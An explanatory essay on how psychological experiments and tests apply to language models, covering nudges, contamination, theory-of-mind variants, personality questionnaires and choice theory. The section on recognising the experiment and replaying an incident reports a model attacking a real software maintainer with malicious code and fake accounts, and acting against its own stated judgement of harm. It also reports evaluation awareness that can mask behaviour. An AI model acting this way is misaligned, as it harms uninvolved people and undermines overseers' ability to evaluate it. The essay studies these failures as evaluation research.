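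The argument is sound, though limited, and it means that the experimenter has to specify in the prompt which question they are asking. Gui and Toubia therefore gave up blinding, the practice of not telling participants how an experiment works. In the new prompt, they told the model that the price had been drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the draw. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between the predicted and actual purchase rates fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still very large. Across all the models they tested, the error fell by between 1% and more than 60%. The new prompt also helped after they had fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the survey answers. The error on new kinds of product was 0.134 with blinded prompts in both training and testing, and 0.113 with unblinded prompts in both.

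However, the new prompt also changed the model's role. The old prompt described the model as a customer, and the new one described it as an expert in predicting what customers do. Some of the improvement may come from the new role, and changing the role and the explanation separately could show how much.

For someone studying the model itself, unblinding also changes the question to what the model predicts about a shopper. A company that lets an agent do its purchasing needs to know how the agent will respond to a price, and nobody will tell the agent that the price is random. If the agent treats a high price as a sign that other prices are high too, that is part of the behaviour the company needs to know about.

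The fill-in-the-blank test is more useful here because it can reveal what else changes with the manipulation. In the example of the relocated shop, the auditor could ask the model, in separate sessions, what rent the shop pays and how long the owner has been in business. If the answers differ between the two versions of the file, the extra approvals may have little to do with the street.

### Cues with too large an effect

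Sometimes a manipulation changes the intended detail, but the response is disproportionately large. In behavioural economics, a "nudge" is a small change in how options are presented that predictably steers people without removing any option, such as marking one as the default. In the shopping experiment by Cherep and colleagues, agents reacted far more than people did to altered prices, ratings and other cues.

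The same team's *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) used a task in which a player must decide how to make a choice as well as what to choose. Earlier researchers had given this task to people and built a mathematical model that predicted how nudges would affect them. Cherep and colleagues gave the task to language models. In some conditions they labelled one option as the default, and in others they made a suggestion before or after the language model chose. The language models were much more sensitive to the nudges than people were. Standard remedies made their way of deciding more like people's, but they remained overly sensitive to nudges.

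This sensitivity may have a different cause in models than in people. A person may accept a default to save effort. A model has no such reason, but its developers have trained it to follow instructions, and it may treat the word "default" as a hint about what the user wants. Lin warns of a similar problem with prompts such as "Describe how a highly conscientious person would organize their week", which mostly test whether a model follows instructions. An experimenter could check by telling the model that the label was assigned at random. If the effect disappears, the model was probably treating the label as information, but if it persists, the word alone may be causing it.

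Hypersensitivity also makes ordinary experimental mistakes more damaging. Suppose an experimenter accidentally prints one of three equally good options in bold. If this raises the share of people who choose it from 33% to 38%, the study has a small bias, but if a model's share rises from 33% to 90%, the study mainly measures the effect of bold type.

### Recognising the experiment

Some participants already know the test material. A psychology student, for example, may have seen the bat-and-ball puzzle in a lecture. Others guess what a study is about and change their behaviour to suit what they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Researchers try to prevent this with blinding, and often with a cover story as well.

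A language model is much more likely than a typical participant to have already seen a published experiment. GPT-3's training data probably included many of Binz and Schulz's vignettes. Lin calls this training-data contamination and advises researchers to write several new versions of published items, instead of reusing them word for word, and compare the results. If a model does well on one version but badly on another with the same meaning, it is probably retrieving an answer from its training data.

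New wording doesn't always prevent this. GPT-3 still gave 10 cents as the price of the ball when the altered problem no longer made sense. New materials may also soon stop being new, because developers may train the next model on the paper that contains them.

A model can also recognise a test that it has never seen before, which is called evaluation awareness. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured it in eight recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They put each model through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, recorded how often it attacked outsiders with no part in the exercise, and searched its chains of thought for two kinds of suspicion.

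A model that suspects its surroundings are simulated might attack more readily than it would if it took the victims to be real, and the test would then make it look worse than it is. The test could also make it look better than it is, because a model might hold back if it suspects an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as its developers intend.

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and each of the other models in fewer than 10%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that it was at least partly an alignment evaluation. The 2% figure may be too low because a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing, and the 45% figure may be too high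 because asking about the purpose can lead the model to look for a hidden one.

Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment evaluation, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop came from better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or evaluation awareness explains the newer models' better behaviour.

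### Replaying an incident

AISI built these exercises after a real incident. In July 2026, it asked Mythos 5, with internet access and its safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had no connection with the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

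During the incident, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have attacked because it took them for simulated characters. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident from just before the model submitted the code. Agents on long tasks often work from a summary of their earlier work, because the full record would not fit in the context. The researchers edited this summary to include as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In some replays, they let the model carry on, with a simulator standing in for the internet. In others, they stopped the model and asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

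If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it was mistaken about the maintainer, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attacks. With about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which Järviniemi and colleagues find concerning. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. But the drop from 100% is just as informative, because it shows that an explicit ban changed the model's behaviour far more than facts about who would be harmed.

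Six of the seven models compared often attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models. Asking about harm is itself a manipulation, because it draws attention to something the model may not have considered during a long task. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the model had reached the same judgement while it was attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have taught Mythos 5 to answer direct questions well without having the same effect on how it acts during difficult tasks.

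Anthropic also replayed the incident. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Because the replays start from a moment known to have led to an attack, these percentages measure how likely each model is to attack in that situation, not how often Mythos 5 would attack in a new test. The 100 simulated exercises are better evidence of whether the behaviour occurs elsewhere.

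### How well the usual remedies work

Psychologists face the same problems with people, who also react to the order of options, read too much into details, follow cues and guess what a study is about. Experimenters have remedies for all of these problems, and some work better on models than on people.

Lin recommends factorial designs, which combine the manipulation with changes that ought not to matter. An auditor could combine two names with two orders of the options, two sets of labels and five wordings, which makes 40 versions of every file. A model can judge the same file afresh 40 times, which no loan officer could do. If the gap between the names goes the same way in nearly all of the 20 comparisons, the form of the prompt is not responsible for it. If the gap appears only with the labels "(A)" and "(B)", it depends on the labels. The auditor can also average the results over the wordings,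 as survey researchers do.

Factorial designs are much less useful against unstated assumptions, because they can only separate factors the experimenter can vary independently. If the model infers the competitor's price from the product's price, rewording the prompt won't separate the effects of the two prices. Lin advises experimenters to fix such background facts in the prompt. But Gui and Toubia's cola example shows that adding these facts can distort the choice in a different way, so it is worth running the experiment both with and without them.

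New materials stop a model from reciting a known answer, but they do less to hide the test, because a new exercise can look as artificial as an old one. Researchers who study people can ask participants at the end whether they guessed the purpose, leave out those who did, and recruit others. Every session with a model uses the same weights, so there are no naive participants to recruit. An experimenter can leave out sessions in which the model's output mentions a possible test, but the model may have detected signs of one in other sessions without mentioning them. GPT-6 Astra seemed so aware of being in a simulation that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their replay results. They are now trying to make their simulations more realistic, which may work until models get better at spotting them.

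Manipulation checks are also less informative about a model than about a person. In a study of people, the experimenter might ask afterwards whether the borrower in the file was employed, to check that participants noticed the detail that varied. In most of the replays with several additions, Mythos 5 would have passed such a check, since it said that the attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. A correct answer to a separate question shows that a model can use the information when asked, but not that the information influenced what it did.

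## Does a test made for people measure the same thing in a model?

A test of twenty subtraction problems covers a tiny fraction of those a teacher could set, but teachers rely on such tests because pupils' mistakes follow patterns. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 26 to 52 − 38, and will make the same mistake on every problem that requires borrowing. A few well-chosen problems reveal this habit. A pupil who gets them right can almost certainly subtract, since hardly any child has a method that works on those problems and fails on others.

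Psychologists call the property they want to measure, such as extraversion or skill at subtraction, a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures its construct, and it can be valid for one kind of test-taker but not for another. For example, a program that only looks up stored answers to two-digit subtractions would pass a pupil's test of two-digit subtraction but could not answer 312 − 157.

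### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put this reasoning into mathematical form. Take a concept such as the haiku, a three-line poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Let X be the set of all texts that bear on it. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each text in X a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct. People hold a limited set of interpretations, F_h, most of them mistaken. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions S for which

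if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

In other words, nobody with a human misunderstanding can get every question in S right.

Suppose people define a haiku in only three ways: as a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, as one with lines of 5, 8 and 5, or as any three-line poem. A single poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is then a keystone, because only someone with the correct definition will reject it. But suppose a model accepts any three-line poem about nature. If the test poem is about traffic, the model will reject it and pass the test, despite being wrong about haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend, and they call each text that such a model gets wrong a potemkin. A keystone for people is sure to work on models only if every misunderstanding a model can have is one that people can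 also have.

To find out how common potemkins are, the researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. Each model then had to apply the concepts it had defined correctly, by judging whether an example fitted, writing an example under a constraint, or editing an example so that it did or didn't fit.

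The models got 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme. In the judging task, the models misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples. The paper reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

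The second procedure looks for contradictions, so it needs no human graders. A model writes an example or a non-example of a concept and then judges its own work in a separate request. Nine models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In another test, whenever a model got a benchmark question right, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. It also graded versions of the answers in which it had planted a subtle error. About 31% of the grades differed from those expected. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because it misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake.

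Some of the 31% may reflect poor proofreading, because a model that approved everything would miss every planted error. Models that did well on one of the two measures often did badly on the other, so the measures probably don't reflect a single property called understanding. o3-mini, for instance, almost never contradicted itself about its own examples, but about 33% of its grades were unexpected, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

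People also pass tests without understanding. A student can learn the definition of Pareto optimality (nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off) the night before an exam and be unable to find an example in a table. Mancoridis and colleagues could correctly reply that the definition isn't a keystone for such students, but someone would still have to show that definitions are keystones for people in general. The researchers did not give people the tasks they gave the models. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes. Some of the tasks look hard for anyone, such as inventing a game with nine possible outcomes of which a specified number are Pareto optimal.

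The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required some correct judgements as well as a definition. It only modestly raised the share of cases in which a model got ten further judgements right. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time will reach it in only 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰).

So the percentages don't show that models fail in ways people never do, and they only cover models from 2024 and early 2025. But the argument about validity doesn't depend on them. Whether a short test is enough depends on which mistakes the test-taker might make, and teachers know far more about pupils' mistakes than anyone knows about the mistakes of language models.

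### Tests of theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. In one classic test for children, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but can't see inside, and the child has to say what Sam believes is in the bag. In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-olds on such tests. He argued that we must either accept that the model has theory of mind or doubt the tests.

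Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied by changing the stories so that Sam should no longer expect chocolate:

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" as Sam's belief |
|---|---|
| None (Kosinski's version) | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
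| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another classic test, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that John would look in the basket. But when Ullman asked about Mark, who had moved the cat, the model gave a 99% probability that he too thought it was in the basket.

Ullman's own results were also sensitive to trivial details. He first reported that the model failed a second question about the transparent bag, which asked what Sam loves eating. An extra space in the prompt had caused the failure. Without the space, the model favoured popcorn, the right answer.

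Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, that models struggled with altered versions of such tests, and concluded that the models relied on shallow shortcuts. Lin cites their most dramatic result, in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story put an object on a box instead of in it.

Ullman rejects Kosinski's choice between crediting the model and doubting the test. He argues that we can trust the tests for children and still doubt a machine that passes them, because we don't judge minds by answers alone. Children have had far less text to learn from than language models, and we have reason to think they are built differently. Mancoridis and colleagues later made a similar point with keystones.

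Ullman also assumed that anyone with theory of mind could handle his changes. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) checked this with 757 people, who failed half of the variations. The GPT models also did poorly on them. A wrong answer to an altered story is therefore much weaker evidence against a model than it first appeared.

A model's wrong answer may not come from poor reasoning about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-bag story step by step and found that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container can tell what is in it. A model could lack this common sense about containers and still reason well about what people believe.

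### A failure that hid competence and a success that hid a habit

The main study by Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with people on five kinds of test. GPT-4 matched or beat people on four of them but did worse at recognising a faux pas. In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa says they are horrible and that Jill should replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no.

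GPT-4 understood that Jill would be hurt, but it usually said that the story didn't give enough information to know what Lisa knew. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

1. The model couldn't infer what Lisa knew.
2. It could think of the right answer but couldn't tell which answer was likeliest.
3. It knew which was likeliest but was too cautious to commit itself.

To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every item right, which supports the third explanation and suggests that the original question had measured its willingness to commit to an answer.

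LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on the other tests, beat people on the faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one run. But the correct answer to the key question is "no" in every faux pas story, so a model that always says the speaker didn't know would score well. The researchers then wrote new stories in which the speaker's words implied that they did know. As Lin recounts, LLaMA2-70B failed to tell these apart from neutral stories. Its high score came from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know.

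A psychologist who gave only the standard test would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. A small change to the question and another to the stories revealed the error, and neither required access to the models' internals.

### How newer models do

Most of these failures have since disappeared. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini, which all write a chain of thought before answering. The models passed the classic tests almost without error. Because they might have seen Ullman's stories in training, de Haan and colleagues also wrote new ones based on his changes. The models handled most of these well too, including the ones about the character who can't read and the trusted friend.

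All four models still failed both stories in which an object lies on a container instead of inside it. When the containers were transparent, GPT-5 got partial credit and the other three got none. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. The flower is in plain view when Adu returns, but Claude described this in its reasoning as a classic false-belief task and predicted that he would go to the chest.

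De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. But a model that had learned the usual plot too well would make the same mistake, and so might some people. The researchers didn't test people on the new stories, so it isn't clear that the failure is unique to models.

Reasoning seems to help. Claude earned 71% of the available points on the altered stories with reasoning on and 50% with it off. De Haan and colleagues attribute the gain to greater reliability in finding answers already within the model's reach, rather than to a new kind of ability. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that GPT-5 gave about 100% probability to the place where a character falsely believed an object to be. GPT-4o-mini gave that place only 12% to 35%, apparently because it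 was answering where the object could be.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), however, reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind tests than similar models without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on one test when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, which suggests that it had been matching its reasoning to the options. As with the faux pas question, the test's format had made the model look less capable than it was.

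All of these models are now old, and stronger ones will probably pass the remaining variations. Ullman foresaw that passing them wouldn't settle the question, because a model trained on published variations may pass only because it has seen enough similar stories. New stories that follow the same pattern only partly solve this problem.

### Personality questionnaires

A personality questionnaire has no right answers, so researchers check whether a model's replies go together as they do in people. Someone who agrees with "I am talkative" will usually agree with "I enjoy parties" and disagree with "I am quiet". Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding groups of items that are related in this way. In people, it yields roughly five groups, known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

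Models' answers often don't group the way people's answers do. Lin reports that Peereboom and colleagues found factors that mostly reflected whether agreeing with an item raised or lowered the total score. Sühr and colleagues also found that the grouping found in people's answers fitted models' answers poorly, and that models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts.

An average score can hide a model's tendency to agree with every statement. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The second item counts in reverse, so its 4 becomes a 2. The average is 3, which makes the model look moderately outgoing even though it only agreed with both statements.

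Serapio-García and colleagues, by contrast, reported evidence of valid measurement in some models. Among other things, they checked whether a model's score predicts its behavior outside the questionnaire. For example, a model that scores high on neuroticism should use more words like "hate" and "depressed" when it writes freely. This is better evidence than the questionnaire alone, because a tendency to agree with statements wouldn't obviously lead a model to use such words.

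Other attempts to link scores with behaviour have given mixed results. Lin describes a model that scored low on extraversion but wrote highly extraverted replies to open-ended scenarios. In Milgram's obedience experiment, an authority tells the participant to give a learner electric shocks. In simulated versions, models instructed to be very agreeable disobeyed earlier than models without that instruction. But Ma and colleagues gave models 5,000 neutral words in an adapted word-association test, and the results correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models later wrote.

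Lin takes the successes as a sign that some of the failures come from the questionnaires, not necessarily from a lack of anything to measure. A model may have steady tendencies that show up in what it writes or chooses but not in what it reports about itself. That seems plausible, though a correlation between two tests of emotional language is far from enough to show that a model has a personality.

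Researchers still give models questionnaires made for people. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of these questionnaires, in Russian, to 22 models. Scores on the Big Five and a similar inventory hardly changed across runs and temperatures, while scores for depression and anxiety varied much more. The researchers point out that people's symptoms also vary more than their personality traits.

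Part of that contrast may come from how Fedorinina and colleagues measured variation, which was to divide the standard deviation by the mean. A standard deviation of 2 is 50% of a mean of 4 but 2.5% of a mean of 80, and they acknowledge that some of the largest values came from scales with very low scores. They also say that their "profiles" aren't evidence of traits in the human sense, and that it remains an open question whether such questionnaires are valid for models.

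Models' stable scores remove one obstacle. If a test's reliability is r, its correlation with anything else can't exceed √r, so a test with a reliability of 0.40 can reach at most about 0.63. High reliability raises that limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the test correlates with anything. Lin compares giving a model a questionnaire made for people to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water. The thermometer will show its maximum reading every time, even though the water is hotter than that.

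### When can a model's score be compared with a person's?

Researchers who want to say that a model is more extraverted than the average person need measurement invariance: evidence that the test relates to its construct in the same way in both groups. Suppose that a person's talkativeness, t, runs from −2 to 2, and that people on average answer

"I am talkative" = 3 + t  
"I am quiet" = 3 − t.

Now suppose training has given a model a habit of agreeing, which adds 1 to every answer. If its t is 0, it will answer 4 to both. An observer who applies the human equations will conclude that t is 1 from the first answer and −1 from the second. No single value of t fits both answers, so the observer can tell that the questionnaire works differently in the model.

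The observer could see this only because one item is worded in the opposite direction. If every item resembled "I am talkative", all the answers would be 1 too high, and the model would look more talkative than people. No statistical test on those answers could distinguish a model that answers 1 too high from one that is more talkative.

Statisticians check invariance in three steps. They first check whether the same items cluster together in people and in models. They then check whether answers to each item depend equally strongly on the trait in both groups, and finally whether the same level of the trait produces the same average answer. For questionnaires with a few fixed options, the last step checks whether people and models move from one option to the next at the same level of the trait. Lin holds that direct comparisons of scores are meaningless until a test passes this last step.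 Results from Peereboom and colleagues suggest that some personality questionnaires fail the first step.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Lin's framework combines two traditions that psychologists usually keep separate. One is about what a score means, and the other is about whether a study shows cause and effect. A researcher who studies a model often needs both, because the same answer is both a measurement of the model and the outcome of an experiment. If the measurement is meaningless, so is the experiment's result, even with careful random assignment.

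How much evidence a researcher needs depends on the use of the model. Lin distinguishes four uses, shown here with claims that a bank might make about a model that reads loan applications:

| Use of the model | What the bank might claim | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Research tool | "It correctly picks out each applicant's debts." | Agreement with human readers on files that nobody used to write the prompt |
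| Evaluation target | "It is consistently cautious about lending." | Similar scores across sessions and wordings, items that go together as theory predicts, and scores that predict its verdicts |
| Human simulator | "Its answers match our loan officers' answers." | Most of the above, plus a match with the officers' own data, including how much they vary, and invariance before anyone compares scores |
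| Cognitive model | "It weighs risks by the same process as our officers." | All of the above, plus experiments that alter the model's internals to test the proposed process |

Only the last claim requires access to the model's internals. Researchers can in principle collect evidence for the other three from outputs, but most studies that attribute personality or theory of mind to models have not done so. Lin calls it a category error to conclude that a model has theory of mind because it performs a task well.

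Lin's workflow also covers the wording of tests and conclusions. Conscientiousness in people involves effort and self-discipline, which nobody has shown that a model has. A researcher could instead measure how well a model organises its answers and follows instructions, and call the result a "response-organization tendency". Lin would use the human term only where a test has been shown to measure the same thing in people and models. This would prevent many misunderstandings, but it would also lose some of what made the original test interesting, because decades of research connecting conscientiousness with how people work and live would not automatically apply to the new measure.

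Researchers disagree about how much evidence it takes to apply a psychological term to a model. De Haan and colleagues treat acting as if one had a skill as the same thing as having it, and set aside what a model might experience. On that view, a model that handled every variation of a false-belief story would have theory of mind in their sense of the term. Lin draws on a stricter tradition, in which a test is valid only if the attribute exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause differences in the score. This disagreement matters little to the bank as long as the caution score predicts the model's verdicts, but it matters much more to someone who wants to use findings about cautious people to predict what the model will do in an untested situation.

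Validation also takes time. Lin's workflow has six stages, and researchers must define their claim and validate the test before they run an experiment with it. A company may replace or withdraw the model before the researchers finish.

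## If a model chooses as people do, does it decide as people do?

Suppose a bank's language model and its loan officers give the same verdict on all of 500 files. The bank might conclude that the model weighs risks as the officers do. But different processes can lead to the same verdicts, which is the problem of equifinality. Cherep and colleagues state it formally. Let M be a measure, such as the share of verdicts that match the officers', and let φ be the property of interest, such as the way a decider weighs debt against income. If there are two deciders, a and b, for which

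M(a) = M(b) but φ(a) ≠ φ(b),

then M does not identify φ. More files of the same kind won't help if the two deciders agree on all of them. The bank needs a second measure, B, for which B(a) ≠ B(b) whenever φ(a) ≠ φ(b).

Such measures often need no access to the inside of the system. Cherep and colleagues describe a study in which Raffin and colleagues compared two kinds of controller for moving robots. One kind had learned by trial and error, while the other was a very simple program that repeated a fixed rhythm and was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors became noisy, the learned controllers got much worse, but the simple one kept working because it had never used the sensors. Adding noise therefore made it possible to tell whether a controller relied on its sensors, which was not possible from the benchmark scores.

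Moral judgement is a case where an almost perfect match came apart under a better test. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. The model might have responded to what the scenarios meant, or to their resemblance to sentences in its training data. Either would produce a high correlation on published scenarios. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed much more than the text did. These are four of the average ratings before and after the change, with negative numbers for immoral acts:

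| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him becomes to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour becomes an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself becomes before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers becomes copying notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

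In the first three, people's ratings changed and the model's hardly did, as the resemblance explanation predicts. In the fourth, the model's rating changed more than people's did, so meaning had some effect on its ratings. The mosquito result also has a less damaging explanation. Chatbots get a lot of text with mistakes in it, and GPT-4o mini may have rated the sentence that the writer probably meant to type. Either way, the correlation of 0.95 did not show that a model would respond to new scenarios as people do.

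### Same choices, different weights

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had a more precise account of people to test against, a theory of choice that Shleifer had developed with Bordalo and others. A shopper is choosing between a standard jar of jam and a fancy one, which is better but costs more. She values each jar at

u = α_Q q − α_P p,

where q is its quality, p is its price, and the two α's are the amounts of attention she gives to each. She buys the fancy jar if

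α_Q (q₁ − q₀) > α_P (p₁ − p₀).

According to the theory, context affects the choice in two steps. The shopper first places the purchase in a category she knows from experience, either a treat ("hedonic") or a practical errand ("functional"). Jam in an organic farm shop resembles past treats, while jam in a convenience store resembles past errands. She then focuses on quality if the purchase is a treat and on price if it is an errand.

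If more shoppers buy the fancy jam in the farm shop, that fits the theory, but it doesn't show that their attention has shifted. Suppose a shopper's weights on quality and price are both normally 1, and the fancy jar is 4 units better and 5 units more expensive. She doesn't buy it, since 4 − 5 = −1. In the farm shop, she might buy it because her weight on quality rises to 1.5, which gives 6 − 5 = 1. Or she might buy it because being there adds a bonus of 2 to anything fancy, which gives 4 − 5 + 2 = 1. A jar that is 8 units better and 11 units more expensive would separate the two processes. She would buy it with the new weight (12 − 11 = 1) but not with the bonus (8 − 11 + 2 = −1).

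Sun and colleagues did this on a large scale. They had one language model write five versions of each of 100 products, rising in price and quality, and another score the quality from 0 to 100. Pairing neighbouring versions, in both orders, gave 800 choices. Each choice came either with a plain statement that the buyer needed the product or with one of ten cues, which formed five pairs:

| What varied | Hedonic cue | Functional cue |
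|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curiosity or an upgrade | Routine replacement |
| Web page | Curated, with staff picks | Sorted by price |
| Payment | Gift card | Checking account |
| Justification | A treat after a small reward | An ordinary purchase |
| Focus | How the product would improve the experience | How to complete the purchase |

That made 8,800 problems. The researchers repeated all of them with the premium price multiplied by each of ten factors between one and two (88,000 more problems), and with each of five small differences in the premium product's quality (another 44,000). They tested 12 models, from small ones with public weights to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

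Every model chose the premium product more often with the hedonic cues, as people did in earlier studies. On average the models were more than twice as likely to choose it. The "treat" cue raised the rate by 248% over its functional counterpart, and the gift card raised it by 36%. A researcher who recorded only choices could have concluded that language models respond to context like human shoppers.

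The repeated problems made it possible to check the weights. For the ten models that revealed their raw scores, Sun and colleagues fitted

ℓ = β_H H + β_R log r + β_HR H log r + controls + noise.

Here ℓ is the model's score for the premium product minus its score for the standard one, and H is 1 for a hedonic cue and 0 for a functional one. In the price problems, r is the factor that multiplied the premium price, and in the quality problems it is the ratio of the two quality scores. The coefficient β_H works like the bonus in the jam example. The key coefficient, β_HR, measures how much the cue changes the model's sensitivity to price or quality, and the theory predicts that it is positive in both cases. A positive β_HR makes price count for less, because a higher price lowers the premium product's score, and makes quality count for more, because higher quality raises that score.

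Of the 50 combinations of ten models and five pairs of cues, only 26% showed the human pattern for both price and quality. Another 12% showed the opposite pattern for both, and the remaining 62% matched the human pattern for one and reversed it for the other. Choosing each direction at random would produce the full human pattern 25% of the time.

All of the models still favoured lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of cue, so their choices were not random. Doubling the premium product's price relative to the standard one's made them 15 percentage points less likely to choose it, and doubling its relative quality made them 44 points more likely to. The researchers estimated these sensitivities precisely, and the cues did change them, but in directions that depended on the model and the cue. Qwen 3 32B, for example, became more sensitive to both price and quality under the cue about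 improving the experience, and less sensitive to both under the cue about curiosity or an upgrade. The curated web page produced the human pattern in six of the ten models, and the reason for shopping produced it in none.

This is good evidence that the models did not shift their weights as the theory describes. Whether they decide differently from people also depends on whether the theory is right about people. Sun and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so we also have to assume that these cues would affect people as similar cues did in earlier studies. Giving people even a few hundred of the price and quality problems would make the comparison much stronger.

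### The parts of the human theory that fit

The theory's first step, in which the shopper puts the purchase into a category, did much better. Sun and colleagues tested it in three ways on seven of the smaller models.

They began some prompts with eight purchases of other products, without saying what the buyer had chosen, and ended them with a question that had no cue. The models chose the premium product 49% of the time when all eight purchases had functional cues and 74% of the time when all eight had hedonic cues. The theory predicts this, because a shopper who remembers more treats is more likely to see the next purchase as a treat.

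They then had GPT 5.4 rate how hedonic each product was. It rated measuring tape and dish soap as the most functional, and watercolour paints and greeting cards as the most hedonic. The cues changed choices most for products near the middle of the scale, as expected if a cue matters only when a product's category is unclear.

The cues also changed the raw scores most when the model had been nearly undecided without a cue. This counts against the simplest alternative to the theory, a fixed bonus for fancy products, which would change the scores by the same amount in every case.

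It does not rule out other explanations, and Sun and colleagues say they did not try to separate them. One explanation they mention is that a model infers from the cues what its user is like and then picks what such a person would want. Eight hedonic purchases suggest a buyer who likes treats, so this explanation also predicts the jump from 49% to 74%. An experimenter could test it by attributing the eight purchases to a different customer. If the jump disappeared, the model had probably been drawing conclusions about the buyer.

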